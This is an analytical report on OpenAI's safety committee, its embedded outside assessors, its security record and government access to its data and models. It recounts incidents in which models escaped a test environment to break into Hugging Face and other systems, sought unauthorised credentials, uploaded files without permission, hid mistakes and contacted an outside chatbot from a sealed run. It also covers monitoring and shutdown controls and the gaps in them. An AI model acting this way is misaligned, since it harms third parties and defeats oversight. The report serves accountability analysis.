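On September 12, 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. All four study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* contains the most important terms for the committee. For six weeks from early December 2026, Transluce's staff will work inside OpenAI and check whether its tests catch deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI may remove confidential information from the public report, but the committee will get the complete findings. Transluce can also take disputes over access directly to the committee. The committee's members will therefore get information that management did not write, which they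 are not known to have had before.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. It is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it finds something alarming in one of those models, the committee may be the only independent body to hear about it, and outsiders would have to trust the committee to act.

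Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They may publicly explain the conditions they work under. But if an employee not on an approved list contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots".

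OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. The assessors could also ask to speak to people who were not on the list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and the investigations, which were voluntary for OpenAI, but thought the terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. He also thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

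Von Arx's complaint is serious for the committee because its members already receive documents but lack people who can walk around the building and hear what the documents leave out. Most of the assessors' terms restrict that kind of contact.

### What Hedley and Calvin expected

Not For Private Gain's November 2025 assessment of the final deal called the approval right the most important improvement on the original plan, though it said the restructuring as a whole plainly did not advance OpenAI's charitable mission. Four lawyers signed it, including Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018 and later campaigned against the restructuring, and Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small AI policy group.

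They doubted that the committee would use it well. They wrote that it was unrealistic to expect part-time directors alone to control such a company, and that the committee would need full-time staff and consulting experts to be "more than a rubber stamp". Calvin sounded more hopeful in an Associated Press interview that month. He called himself "cautiously optimistic" and thought Kolter a good choice. He said that the commitments could be "a really big deal if the board members take them seriously", but that they could also turn out to be just words on paper.

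The signatories listed signs to watch for over the following year, and by September 2026 the results were mixed. The nonprofit still had no chief executive and no known staff for oversight. OpenAI had not published the resolution that defines the committee's powers. The 2026 review, which Calvin signed but Hedley did not, rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with its promises to provide the nonprofit with resources and to put the mission first on safety issues. It rated OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to halt releases, based on Kolter's testimony.

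The lack of staff seems the more serious failing, because it affects everything else the committee does. Two formal delays show that its members will act on a problem they have seen. But part-time directors have little of the time or technical help needed to find problems that managers have missed or would rather not discuss.

### Who sits on the committee now

In September 2026 the committee gained a second specialist in AI safety, Paul Christiano. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He was joining because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and he wrote that his decision neither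 endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices.

Under the mission-only rule, a member who puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% within three years cannot weigh profits against that risk, and so has a strong reason to vote for delay when the evidence is doubtful. Christiano listed slowing development among the steps that AI companies can take. He also said he was encouraged by how seriously the other members took the issues, which is one of the few descriptions of the committee from someone who has joined it.

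Christiano wrote that he was joining the nonprofit's board and did not mention the company's. If he sits only on the nonprofit's board, he would be the second nonprofit-only director that the attorneys general wanted by late October 2026. Delaware required two nonprofit directors who do not serve on the company's board, and a newcomer would count. California's wording is "at least one current NFP director", where NFP means the nonprofit. Read literally, that could require someone who was already a director in October 2025, such as Nakasone, to give up the company seat. California's attorney general may well not insist on such a narrow reading.

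The committee therefore probably has five members in December 2026: Kolter, who chairs it, Christiano, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. The evidence that Nakasone still serves is good but about a year old. O'Brien's November 2025 interview with Kolter listed Nakasone as a member, and no announcement of his departure since then is known.

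## Whether OpenAI's security has improved and what Nakasone's seat contributed

Since Nakasone joined the committee, OpenAI has tightened its internal controls, hired a second security chief and spent heavily on monitoring its models. It also had its worst known security failure in July 2026, when models it was testing broke into another company's systems. OpenAI is not known to have credited Nakasone with any particular measure, so the evidence for his influence is indirect.

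### The promises of September 2024

The committee's recommendations, which the board adopted on September 16, 2024, included a section on security. OpenAI said it was adding staff to its round-the-clock security teams and pursuing "expanded internal information segmentation", so that fewer employees could see each project. It was also "carefully evaluating" an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which AI companies could warn one another about attacks, as banks and electricity suppliers have long done through theirs. The company gave no deadlines, budgets or staff numbers, so outsiders can judge only whether it moved in the right direction.

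| Promise of September 2024 | What OpenAI is known to have done | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate information inside the company | Required specific clearance for sensitive projects | One newspaper report, citing unnamed people |
| Add staff for round-the-clock monitoring | Strengthened its cybersecurity team by July 2025 and was recruiting a global head of detection and response in June 2026 | No staff numbers |
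| Consider a centre for sharing threat information across the industry | Began publishing its own models' incidents in September 2026, a much narrower step | OpenAI had promised only to evaluate the idea |

The evidence on separating information comes from a July 2025 Financial Times report. People close to OpenAI described "information tenting", in which employees need clearance to work on a sensitive project or discuss it with those working on it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI handled o1 this way under the codename Strawberry. The company released a preview of o1 four days before announcing the September promise, so it had probably started tenting before the committee recommended more of it.

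In the same report, Futurism wrote that OpenAI had acted on the second promise by strengthening its cybersecurity team. In June 2026, OpenAI was still advertising for a *Global Detection and Response Lead* to oversee how the whole company detects and responds to attacks. The advertisement could mean that the team was growing or that its leader had left, but either way OpenAI still wanted someone to "own and scale" this work nearly two years after the promise.

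### Tighter controls and new security chiefs

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had installed fingerprint checks around its offices, tightened entry to its data centres and begun vetting staff more thoroughly. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, company insiders said the effort began in 2024 and sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a competing model. OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment in security and not a response to any one incident. Several outlets repeated the story, but all relied on the same article.

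In October 2024, four months after Nakasone's appointment, OpenAI also made Dane Stuckey its chief information security officer, according to SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO*. Stuckey had held the same post at Palantir, a data company that works for military and intelligence agencies. heise's *From Palantir to OpenAI* reported that Matt Knight stayed on as head of security. In December 2025, OpenAI planned to get more outside advice from a Frontier Risk Council, which would bring experienced cyber defenders into close contact with its teams, according to Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025).

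Stuckey or Knight, who worked on security full time, is a much likelier designer of the controls of 2025 than any director.

### Copying a model through its answers

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, in which a rival sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival needs only an account to do this, not access to the model's weights. DeepSeek had not publicly responded to the accusation by July 2025, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

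The security measures that OpenAI sped up after DeepSeek's release, such as fingerprint locks and project clearances, guard against spies and careless employees. They could not have prevented the distillation that OpenAI complained about, because the copier uses the model as a customer. OpenAI may have sped them up because it took DeepSeek's success as a sign that Chinese rivals would try other methods too.

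A company can limit distillation by spotting customers whose questions look like an effort to collect training data. OpenAI now has AI agents and human investigators search for such customers and combine evidence from several accounts, since a careful copier will spread the work among many. Its *Security* news page lists a September 30, 2026 post on "disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign". By then OpenAI was treating copying as a continuing threat, but nobody outside the company can tell how many campaigns it missed.

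OpenAI is not known to have lost any model weights since June 2024. This could be because its defences are good, because nobody has made a serious attempt to steal the weights, or because a theft went unnoticed.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. The models got out of the test environment, compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers store and share AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they were trying to complete the test.

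Fortune (2026) reported that the models reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and credentials. OpenAI described the private data they accessed as limited. Ten days after OpenAI's first announcement, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reported that OpenAI had found more victims, including customers' environments on other companies' AI infrastructure. The main intruder was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

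OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident on July 5 and told the public on July 21. It investigated with the security company CrowdStrike and with Hugging Face, whose chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised the cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The research groups METR and Redwood Research wrote their own reports. On August 26 OpenAI published its findings and called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

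OpenAI had missed earlier warning signs. Its investigation traced them back weeks and found that training may have accidentally encouraged some of the behaviour, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). During one training run, agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. Not For Private Gain said the problem began two months before the disclosure and called the incident the most significant test so far of the committee's oversight. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that in a separate case in May, thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website.

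The failure happened partly because OpenAI did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. Before July, it focused its monitoring on models in use inside the company and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. In hindsight, it had underestimated the danger of experiments.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts thought basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, said that models had advanced faster than the company expected, but also that there were "things internally that we can change and improve".

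If the experts are right, the incident reflects badly on the committee as well as the engineers. Nakasone, a former head of Cyber Command, did not need to understand machine learning to ask whether a network used for practising attacks was properly cut off from the internet. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether he asked, or what answer he got.

### What OpenAI changed

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each run, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the latest models it meant to release. It rebuilt its networks so that no single break-in should let a model reach the internet or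 another internal network.

Monitoring became much broader and more expensive. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Aschenbrenner had accused managers of avoiding this kind of expense, and OpenAI accepted it only after its models had broken into another company.

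On September 16 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. In some of them, models had uploaded files to public websites without permission, looked for credentials they weren't authorized to use, or hidden their mistakes. In one case, agents whose instructions restricted them to local files put a workbook on public hosting services, which would have been a data leak if an employee had done it.

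The same day, OpenAI set out rules for disclosing such cases, which any employee may flag. It aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but allows longer when other companies are involved. This is more open than its handling of the 2023 intrusion. However, the rules concern misbehaving models, and it is unclear whether they would require OpenAI to announce a break-in by human hackers.

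OpenAI published a fuller account of its defences on November 18. It now trains models without an internet connection and uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A central control system can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI said one reason for these strict measures was the scale of its work, as its researchers had once set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

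A later failure shows more about how the new system works than the description does. On September 20, an agent in a sealed training environment sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to check three minutes later, and staff stopped the run after about two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers.

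The detection was a clear improvement on the missed warnings before July, but the stop was slow. Under the rule announced in August, staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. Either OpenAI did not give this alert the highest priority or its staff missed the limit. The 35-second stop would have saved little time, because the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order.

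Models that leave the research environment for use inside the company can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and monitors all the models' activity, especially for attempts to send data outside. It gives them this access because they are more useful with it, though much of the material is the same kind that a hacker broke in to read on an internal employee forum in 2023.

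### Where the European inquiry stands

In October 2026, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their models' attacks on outside organisations. By December it was assessing their replies. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission was also examining the German website case and had received an incident report on it from OpenAI.

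The Commission enforces the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, and can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. It gained that power over developers of general-purpose models only on August 2, after the Hugging Face incident. Lawyers also dispute whether the law covers these cases, since it exempts research and the models escaped during tests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission could answer that the companies failed to assess the risks of that research. A formal investigation might produce the first official outside findings on OpenAI's controls, even without a fine.

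### What can be credited to Nakasone

The closest public link between Nakasone's board seat and OpenAI's security comes from coverage of the Financial Times report. City AM described his seat and Stuckey's hiring as part of OpenAI's growing security operations. The Decoder counted him among the security experts the company had "hired", though he joined as a director, not an employee. Neither connected him to a specific security control.

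The committee has a stronger claim to credit for OpenAI's security changes than Nakasone does. The security promises of September 2024 were among its recommendations, and OpenAI said the idea for an information-sharing centre came from the committee's review. Nakasone may have suggested the centre, since it resembles the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center that the NSA created under him, but Rob Joyce could just as easily have done so. Joyce advised the committee from its first day and had been the NSA's cybersecurity director, according to Carrier Management (2024). Knight was a member during the review and had good reason to recommend more staff for his own department.

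Since that review, OpenAI has described the committee as overseeing security decisions that others make. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, company leaders approve or reject the safeguards that internal advisers recommend, and the committee oversees those choices. The committee has a similar role at each stage of a model's life in the November account. OpenAI has not identified a safeguard that exists because the committee insisted on it.

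Most of the measures have other explanations. DeepSeek's release came before the hurried controls of 2025, and US officials were warning AI companies about foreign espionage at the time. The Hugging Face incident came before the changes of August 2026. Nakasone may have helped OpenAI respond well to these events, but they would have pushed almost any board to act.

Rivals without a former NSA director on their boards made similar commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found provisions for protecting model weights in the policies of 11 companies. That weakens the idea that OpenAI would not have taken theft seriously without Nakasone, though a written policy is weak evidence of how well a company carries it out.

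Anthropic disclosed a failure similar to OpenAI's, in which its model Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. This kind of incident therefore happened both at a company with Nakasone on its board and at one without him. Two companies are too few to measure the effect of one director. They were also testing similar abilities in the same months, and outsiders know about both cases because the companies disclosed them.

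Nakasone's expertise is in foreign states that break into networks, and success against them is hard to see from outside. If a Chinese intelligence officer obtained an OpenAI employee's password in 2025, found that the account could open only one project, and gave up, journalists would have nothing to report. OpenAI might not know about the attempt either. If it did, it would have good reason to keep quiet, because an announcement would reveal how it detected the attacker.

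OpenAI disclosed so many incidents in 2026 partly because it had begun looking for them, so their number cannot show whether its security was better than in 2024, much less how much of any change was due to Nakasone.

Crediting Nakasone with the clearances of 2025 while excusing him from the failure of 2026 would be inconsistent, because he sat on the committee throughout and there is equally little evidence of his part in either. If he did help, he most likely did so by backing Knight and Stuckey when they asked for money or unpopular rules, and evidence of that would appear only in board papers.

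### What an outside audit could show

An auditor could first use access records to compare how many people and programs could read OpenAI's model weights in June 2024 with how many can now. If the number fell sharply, the company kept the most important part of its promise to separate information. If the old records no longer exist, the auditor could measure current access but not the improvement.

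The next step would be for a hired team to start with an ordinary employee's access and try to reach the weights, using the methods of a capable state. The result would place OpenAI on RAND's five-level scale. The auditor could also stage suspicious activity without warning the staff and time how long they took to notice and stop it. After September 20, that response time would be the more interesting result.

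In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It admitted that it could not yet match the standard of aviation or nuclear power. Even a rough document would help, because an inspector could compare each claim with the actual network. The METR and Redwood reports on Hugging Face showed outsiders one incident after it happened, and the assessors now working inside OpenAI mostly study how its models behave. None of this work tests whether a spy could steal the weights.

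An audit of OpenAI's systems alone could not show what Nakasone contributed. The auditor would also need the committee's minutes, the security budgets that managers proposed and the board approved, and private interviews with Knight and Stuckey. These might show that the committee overruled a refusal to spend money, or that Nakasone asked about test networks before July 2026 and got a misleading answer. Or they might show that he attended, listened and agreed with what the security staff already planned. The auditor could publish such a finding without helping attackers, so the need to keep its defences secret is no reason for OpenAI to withhold it.

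## Whether the government gained access to OpenAI's data or models

The controls that OpenAI has added since 2024 guard against theft and models escaping human control. They do not protect against an agency with a valid court order, which the company must obey. A US agency that wanted to read everything one person typed into ChatGPT over the past year could get a warrant, use foreign intelligence powers, try to buy the conversations, or ask a friendly OpenAI director for a favour.

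### A warrant or a subpoena

Police and the FBI can request user data through OpenAI's online portal for government requests. Under the policy in effect since January 1 (OpenAI, 2026), they can obtain account details, such as a name, an email address and payment records, with a subpoena or court order, but they need a search warrant or its equivalent to obtain conversations. US law has made roughly this distinction for online services since the Stored Communications Act of 1986.

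The request must identify the account, the kind of records and the period, and OpenAI hands over only the data the request covers. If investigators fear that the user will delete the chats, they can ask the company to preserve them for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek a warrant.

OpenAI promises to notify users before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids notice. Judges sometimes forbid it temporarily, and the company then notifies the user when the gag order expires. OpenAI may also withhold notice in an emergency or when someone else has taken over the account. A person under criminal investigation therefore has a fair chance of learning about the request, though perhaps months after the police have read the chats.

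Nakasone's seat makes almost no difference to government access by warrant, because a judge decides whether to issue the warrant and the company has little choice about obeying it. The written rules have not loosened since he joined, either. In July 2024, a month after his appointment, OpenAI's policy allowed disclosure in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2024), and the 2026 policy has the same two grounds.

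OpenAI has the most discretion over emergency requests. An official explains why there is no time to get a warrant, and the company decides whether to disclose the data. Managers who wanted to please the police could interpret this rule loosely without violating it, and a director could encourage them to. In the second half of 2025, however, OpenAI received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one.

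An Irish company, OpenAI Ireland, provides ChatGPT to people in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Under OpenAI's policy, a US agency that wants their data must go through diplomatic or similar channels and obtain Irish legal process. The American company could still receive a US order for data it holds itself, and OpenAI does not explain in the policy how it would resolve that conflict.

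### What OpenAI's reports count

OpenAI publishes the number of requests it receives every six months. The figures below for 2024 and 2025 come from its reports, and those for 2026 come from its *Trust & transparency* page.

| Type of request | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Conversations and files | 13 | 75 | 146 |
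| Emergencies | 1 | 10 | 28 |

Requests for account details and for conversations each rose about elevenfold in a year and a half. ChatGPT has gained users, and more investigators have probably thought to request their data.

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of 224 government requests for account details and 62 of 75 requests for conversations. The requests for conversations covered 84 accounts. The published counts do not separate requests that OpenAI resisted from those for which it had no data.

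Between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025, OpenAI's disclosure rate for account details fell from 75% to 65%, while its rate for conversations rose from 77% to 83%. These mixed changes don't suggest that OpenAI was becoming steadily more compliant, and the rise means little because the earlier period had only 13 requests for conversations. Both periods came after Nakasone joined, so comparing them cannot establish whether his arrival changed anything.

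The table leaves out national security demands, which worry critics of surveillance most. The government requires companies to report these separately, and only in broad ranges. They include orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which contained Section 702, and national security letters, which can obtain limited information about a user's identity. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI reported 0 to 249 such demands, affecting 0 to 249 accounts.

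OpenAI is not allowed to publish exact figures, so the true number of demands could be zero, and a reader cannot tell from the range how many, if any, were Section 702 orders. OpenAI reports fairly promptly, whereas Anthropic publishes its national security figures once a year, after a one-year delay.

Even so, if the range is accurate, national security orders touched fewer than 250 OpenAI accounts in six months, so agencies were not using such orders to read ChatGPT conversations in bulk. The range does not cover data that an agency buys from a third party, intercepts on its way to OpenAI, or obtains through an illegal favour.

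### An order under Section 702

To target an American, or anyone in the United States, the government generally has to show a judge probable cause to believe the person is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 let the NSA target a foreigner abroad, such as a businessman in São Paulo who used OpenAI's products, without showing a judge anything about him.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes the procedure for Section 702 surveillance. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification that describes how agencies will choose targets, limit what they keep about Americans, and search what they collect. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, reviews these procedures and can approve them for up to a year. The government then directs providers to help, and its analysts select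 the individual targets.

Probably only a few lawyers and engineers at OpenAI would know about the directive, and they could not tell the businessman. He might learn of the surveillance if the government used the material against him in an American court, but most foreign targets are never brought before one.

The programme collects Americans' emails when they write to a target. Most ChatGPT conversations have only one human participant, so an American's words would usually be collected only if the target pasted them in, for instance to have an email translated. Courts disagree about whether agents need a warrant to search for Americans in collected material. According to Brookings, a federal judge in New York agreed in December 2024 that a warrant is needed, while the surveillance court has rejected that argument.

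Section 702 applies only to an "electronic communication service provider". Before April 2024, the term covered telephone companies, email services and businesses that store or process data for the public. Congress then expanded it to include any other service provider with access to equipment that people use, or may use, to send or store communications, but exempted places such as hotels, homes and restaurants.

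OpenAI was plausibly a provider even under the old definition, since it stores users' conversations and processes their text. Its policy cites the Stored Communications Act's procedure for preserving data, which applies to businesses that do this, and the company acknowledges in its transparency report that the government can use FISA to request content. A lawyer could argue that typing to a machine is not communicating with anyone, but the new definition makes that argument harder to win because it depends on access to equipment.

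The wider definition may matter more for the companies that house OpenAI's servers. In principle, the government could direct the owner of a data centre, rather than OpenAI, to help it reach equipment there, and OpenAI's board might never learn of it. Encryption could make the data useless to the government.

A board seat could have some effect if OpenAI itself received a Section 702 directive. The company could not simply refuse, but it could ask the surveillance court to set the directive aside. Yahoo fought directives issued under a predecessor of Section 702, lost in 2008, and had to keep its part in the case secret for years. Few companies would choose an expensive legal fight that they could not tell their customers about. Nakasone, who relied on Section 702 every day at the NSA, would be unlikely to recommend one, and the other directors would take his view seriously. There is no public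 evidence that OpenAI has faced this choice.

### Surveillance after the law lapsed

The April 2024 renewal lasted two years. As it ran out, the Trump administration and some members of Congress wanted to extend the law unchanged, while opponents wanted to require agents to get a warrant before searching Americans' messages. The House rejected an unchanged 18-month extension and a five-year extension with some changes, according to Mondaq, and Congress passed a stopgap extension to April 30. A second short extension moved the deadline to June 12.

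Neither house passed a third extension. A procedural vote failed in the Senate on June 5, when seven Republicans joined Democrats (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). Six days later the House rejected another extension, which needed a two-thirds majority, by 218 votes to 198. Nineteen Republicans voted against it, including Thomas Massie, who said leaders should add a warrant requirement if they wanted Republican votes (DeCamp, *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers*, 2026).

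The law lapsed on June 12, but the surveillance continued because the court had approved a new certification in March, and the law's transition rules keep existing orders and directives in force until they expire. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* had accused the programme's supporters of claiming it would "go dark" to push through a bill without reforms.

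Providers were also less free to stop cooperating than the debate in June suggested. The Congressional Research Service explained that providers that follow existing directives keep their protection from lawsuits, and that the court can hold those that disobey in contempt. In the 2008 case, the court had ruled that directives could remain in force after the law that authorised them expired. The businessman in São Paulo therefore had no more protection from the NSA on June 13 than on June 11.

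In November 2026 the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the director of the CIA asked Congress to restore Section 702. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not decided whether to do so by November 18, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) described the plan as a way to extend the programme before an incoming Democratic majority could reform it. Without a new law, the government will generally need a court order for each target once the certification expires in March 2027. One bill before Congress would also narrow the definition of a provider.

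### A purchase

The NSA could not simply buy the businessman's conversations from OpenAI. The Stored Communications Act generally bars a company that serves the public from disclosing what its customers write without legal process or a specific exception. OpenAI's own policy would also require it to refuse.

This law binds OpenAI but not others who might hold copies of a user's chats. If a browser extension recorded the chats and its maker sold them to a data broker, an agency could try to buy them from the broker without OpenAI's involvement, and the user would have almost no way to find out. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* notes that the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought bulk smartphone location data and did not think it needed a warrant.

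A contract with OpenAI lets an agency use a model. The agency can then run the model on data it already has, including data it bought, and the people in the data would not know. At OpenAI, the national security partnerships team negotiates such deals, senior managers approve them, and directors can support or oppose them. Directors can have more influence over these deals than over access through legal orders, since no judge orders the company to sell.

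### A favour

If the government sought user data as a favour through Nakasone, it would need an employee's help. Handing over the data would also expose OpenAI to lawsuits, because customers can sue a provider that improperly discloses their communications, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The user would find out only if someone disclosed it.

The portal makes such a favour somewhat easier to detect, because every lawful disclosure should match a request there and an auditor could look for exports of users' data that match none. Section 702 directives might be missing from the portal, but people at the company would know about them. Such a favour is the only one of the four routes that depends on a director, and no evidence has emerged that anyone has used it.

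### OpenAI's Pentagon agreement

Much more is known about the government's access to models. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon with models for classified systems. This agreement went well beyond the prototypes in its 2025 contract. The company published parts of the agreement the next day and additions to it on March 2.

The original wording that OpenAI published allowed the Pentagon to use the models "for all lawful purposes". For intelligence work, the Pentagon had to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, FISA and Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that governs much of US spying outside FISA. It could not use the models for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Critics noted that these terms mostly required the Pentagon to obey laws that already applied to it, which left room for a good deal of surveillance.

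Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, replied that the Pentagon had no legal authority to collect or analyse bulk data on Americans from data brokers. Transformer showed that this was wrong, because the Defense Intelligence Agency and the NSA, both part of the Pentagon, had admitted buying such data. Boaz Barak, who works on safety and alignment at OpenAI, said more narrowly that the Pentagon had not asked for help with bulk data and that the agreement did not permit it.

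In March, OpenAI added a ban on domestic surveillance that closed much of this gap because it covers commercially acquired data. An official could no longer easily justify giving the model a data broker's files on Americans by saying they were bought legally.

The ban still has two limits. It applies only if the models are "intentionally" used to watch Americans, so an analyst could ask a model to summarise a foreign target's correspondence, including Americans' replies, without clearly breaking the term. Searching the same messages for a particular American would be harder to excuse. The ban also does not protect the businessman in São Paulo, because he is not a "U.S. person".

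OpenAI also described safeguards beyond the contract's wording. The models run only in the cloud, where the company operates and can update its own filters, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances assist the government. The company says it can end the agreement if the Pentagon breaks it, and that the surveillance and weapons rules mentioned in the contract will apply as they stood in February 2026 even if the government later relaxes them. These safeguards depend on OpenAI noticing misuse on classified systems and being willing to confront a large customer about it.

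OpenAI announced that the NSA would need a new agreement to use its services, but Altman's memo to staff mentioned a modification to the existing contract, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*. The difference could matter because officials might change a classified contract without outsiders noticing, whereas a separate agreement with the NSA would be a bigger step for the company. Altman also admitted that OpenAI should not have rushed to announce the deal.

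The exclusion may not cover Cyber Command, because it is a military command and not an intelligence agency. Cyber Command had bought its own AI training from OpenAI the previous October.

In July 2026 OpenAI published general principles for national security work. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says they apply to the Pentagon agreement and that David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, helped facilitate the process. The principles rule out mass domestic surveillance, which OpenAI defines as a government's surveillance of its own population or others within its jurisdiction, but they "do not categorically exclude" intelligence operations. OpenAI could therefore sign a new agreement with the NSA to analyse foreigners' messages without changing its principles.

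OpenAI does not mention the Safety and Security Committee in the principles. In August it promised $5 million in training, technical support and credits to the public bodies that oversee governments' use of AI. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) said that the company "does not perform an oversight role over the government, nor should it". That position is reasonable for a supplier, but it leaves much of the enforcement to the institutions that critics of the NSA consider too weak.

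### Anthropic's refusal

Just before OpenAI reached its deal, Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed over Anthropic's demand for bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Tech Policy Press found OpenAI's success "perplexing" because OpenAI's first two limits looked the same as Anthropic's demands.

OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal. It said its own deal was possible because the Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and was willing to put that in writing, and because a cloud service could not run fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic had doubted that its limits would hold under the contracts it had seen. OpenAI was willing to rely on current law and its own technical controls, while Anthropic wanted a prohibition that did not depend on how government lawyers read the law.

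The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems. OpenAI publicly opposed the designation and asked the government to offer every AI company the same terms it had given OpenAI. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

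The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. OpenAI can also influence its models, and its agreement depends on this because the company runs and updates the filters. The Pentagon therefore probably objected less to a supplier having such control than to what Anthropic wanted to do with it.

Nakasone could have made officials more willing to trust OpenAI in February, but nobody involved is known to have said so. The companies' different positions explain the outcome well enough without his influence.

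### What the NSA wants

When Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August 2026 that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, the NSA was discussing tests of commercial models with their developers, according to Bennet's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). Trump had created a voluntary process for such access by executive order on June 2, and within days George Osborne, the former British finance minister who manages OpenAI's relations with other countries, said the company would comply, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Restricts Access to Latest AI Models at US Government Request*.

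Testing a model means giving it tasks and studying what it does, which does not require the model weights or any customer's conversations. The NSA can still learn a great deal from these tests about attacks it should prepare for and attacks it could carry out itself.

The government soon asked for more than tests. At the government's request, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 on June 26 and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners. Teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*, which carried a Reuters story, reports that OpenAI shared the partners' details with the authorities. These details are customer information, but they are not conversations, and the partners may well have agreed to share them. The counts of warrants and subpoenas would not include such sharing.

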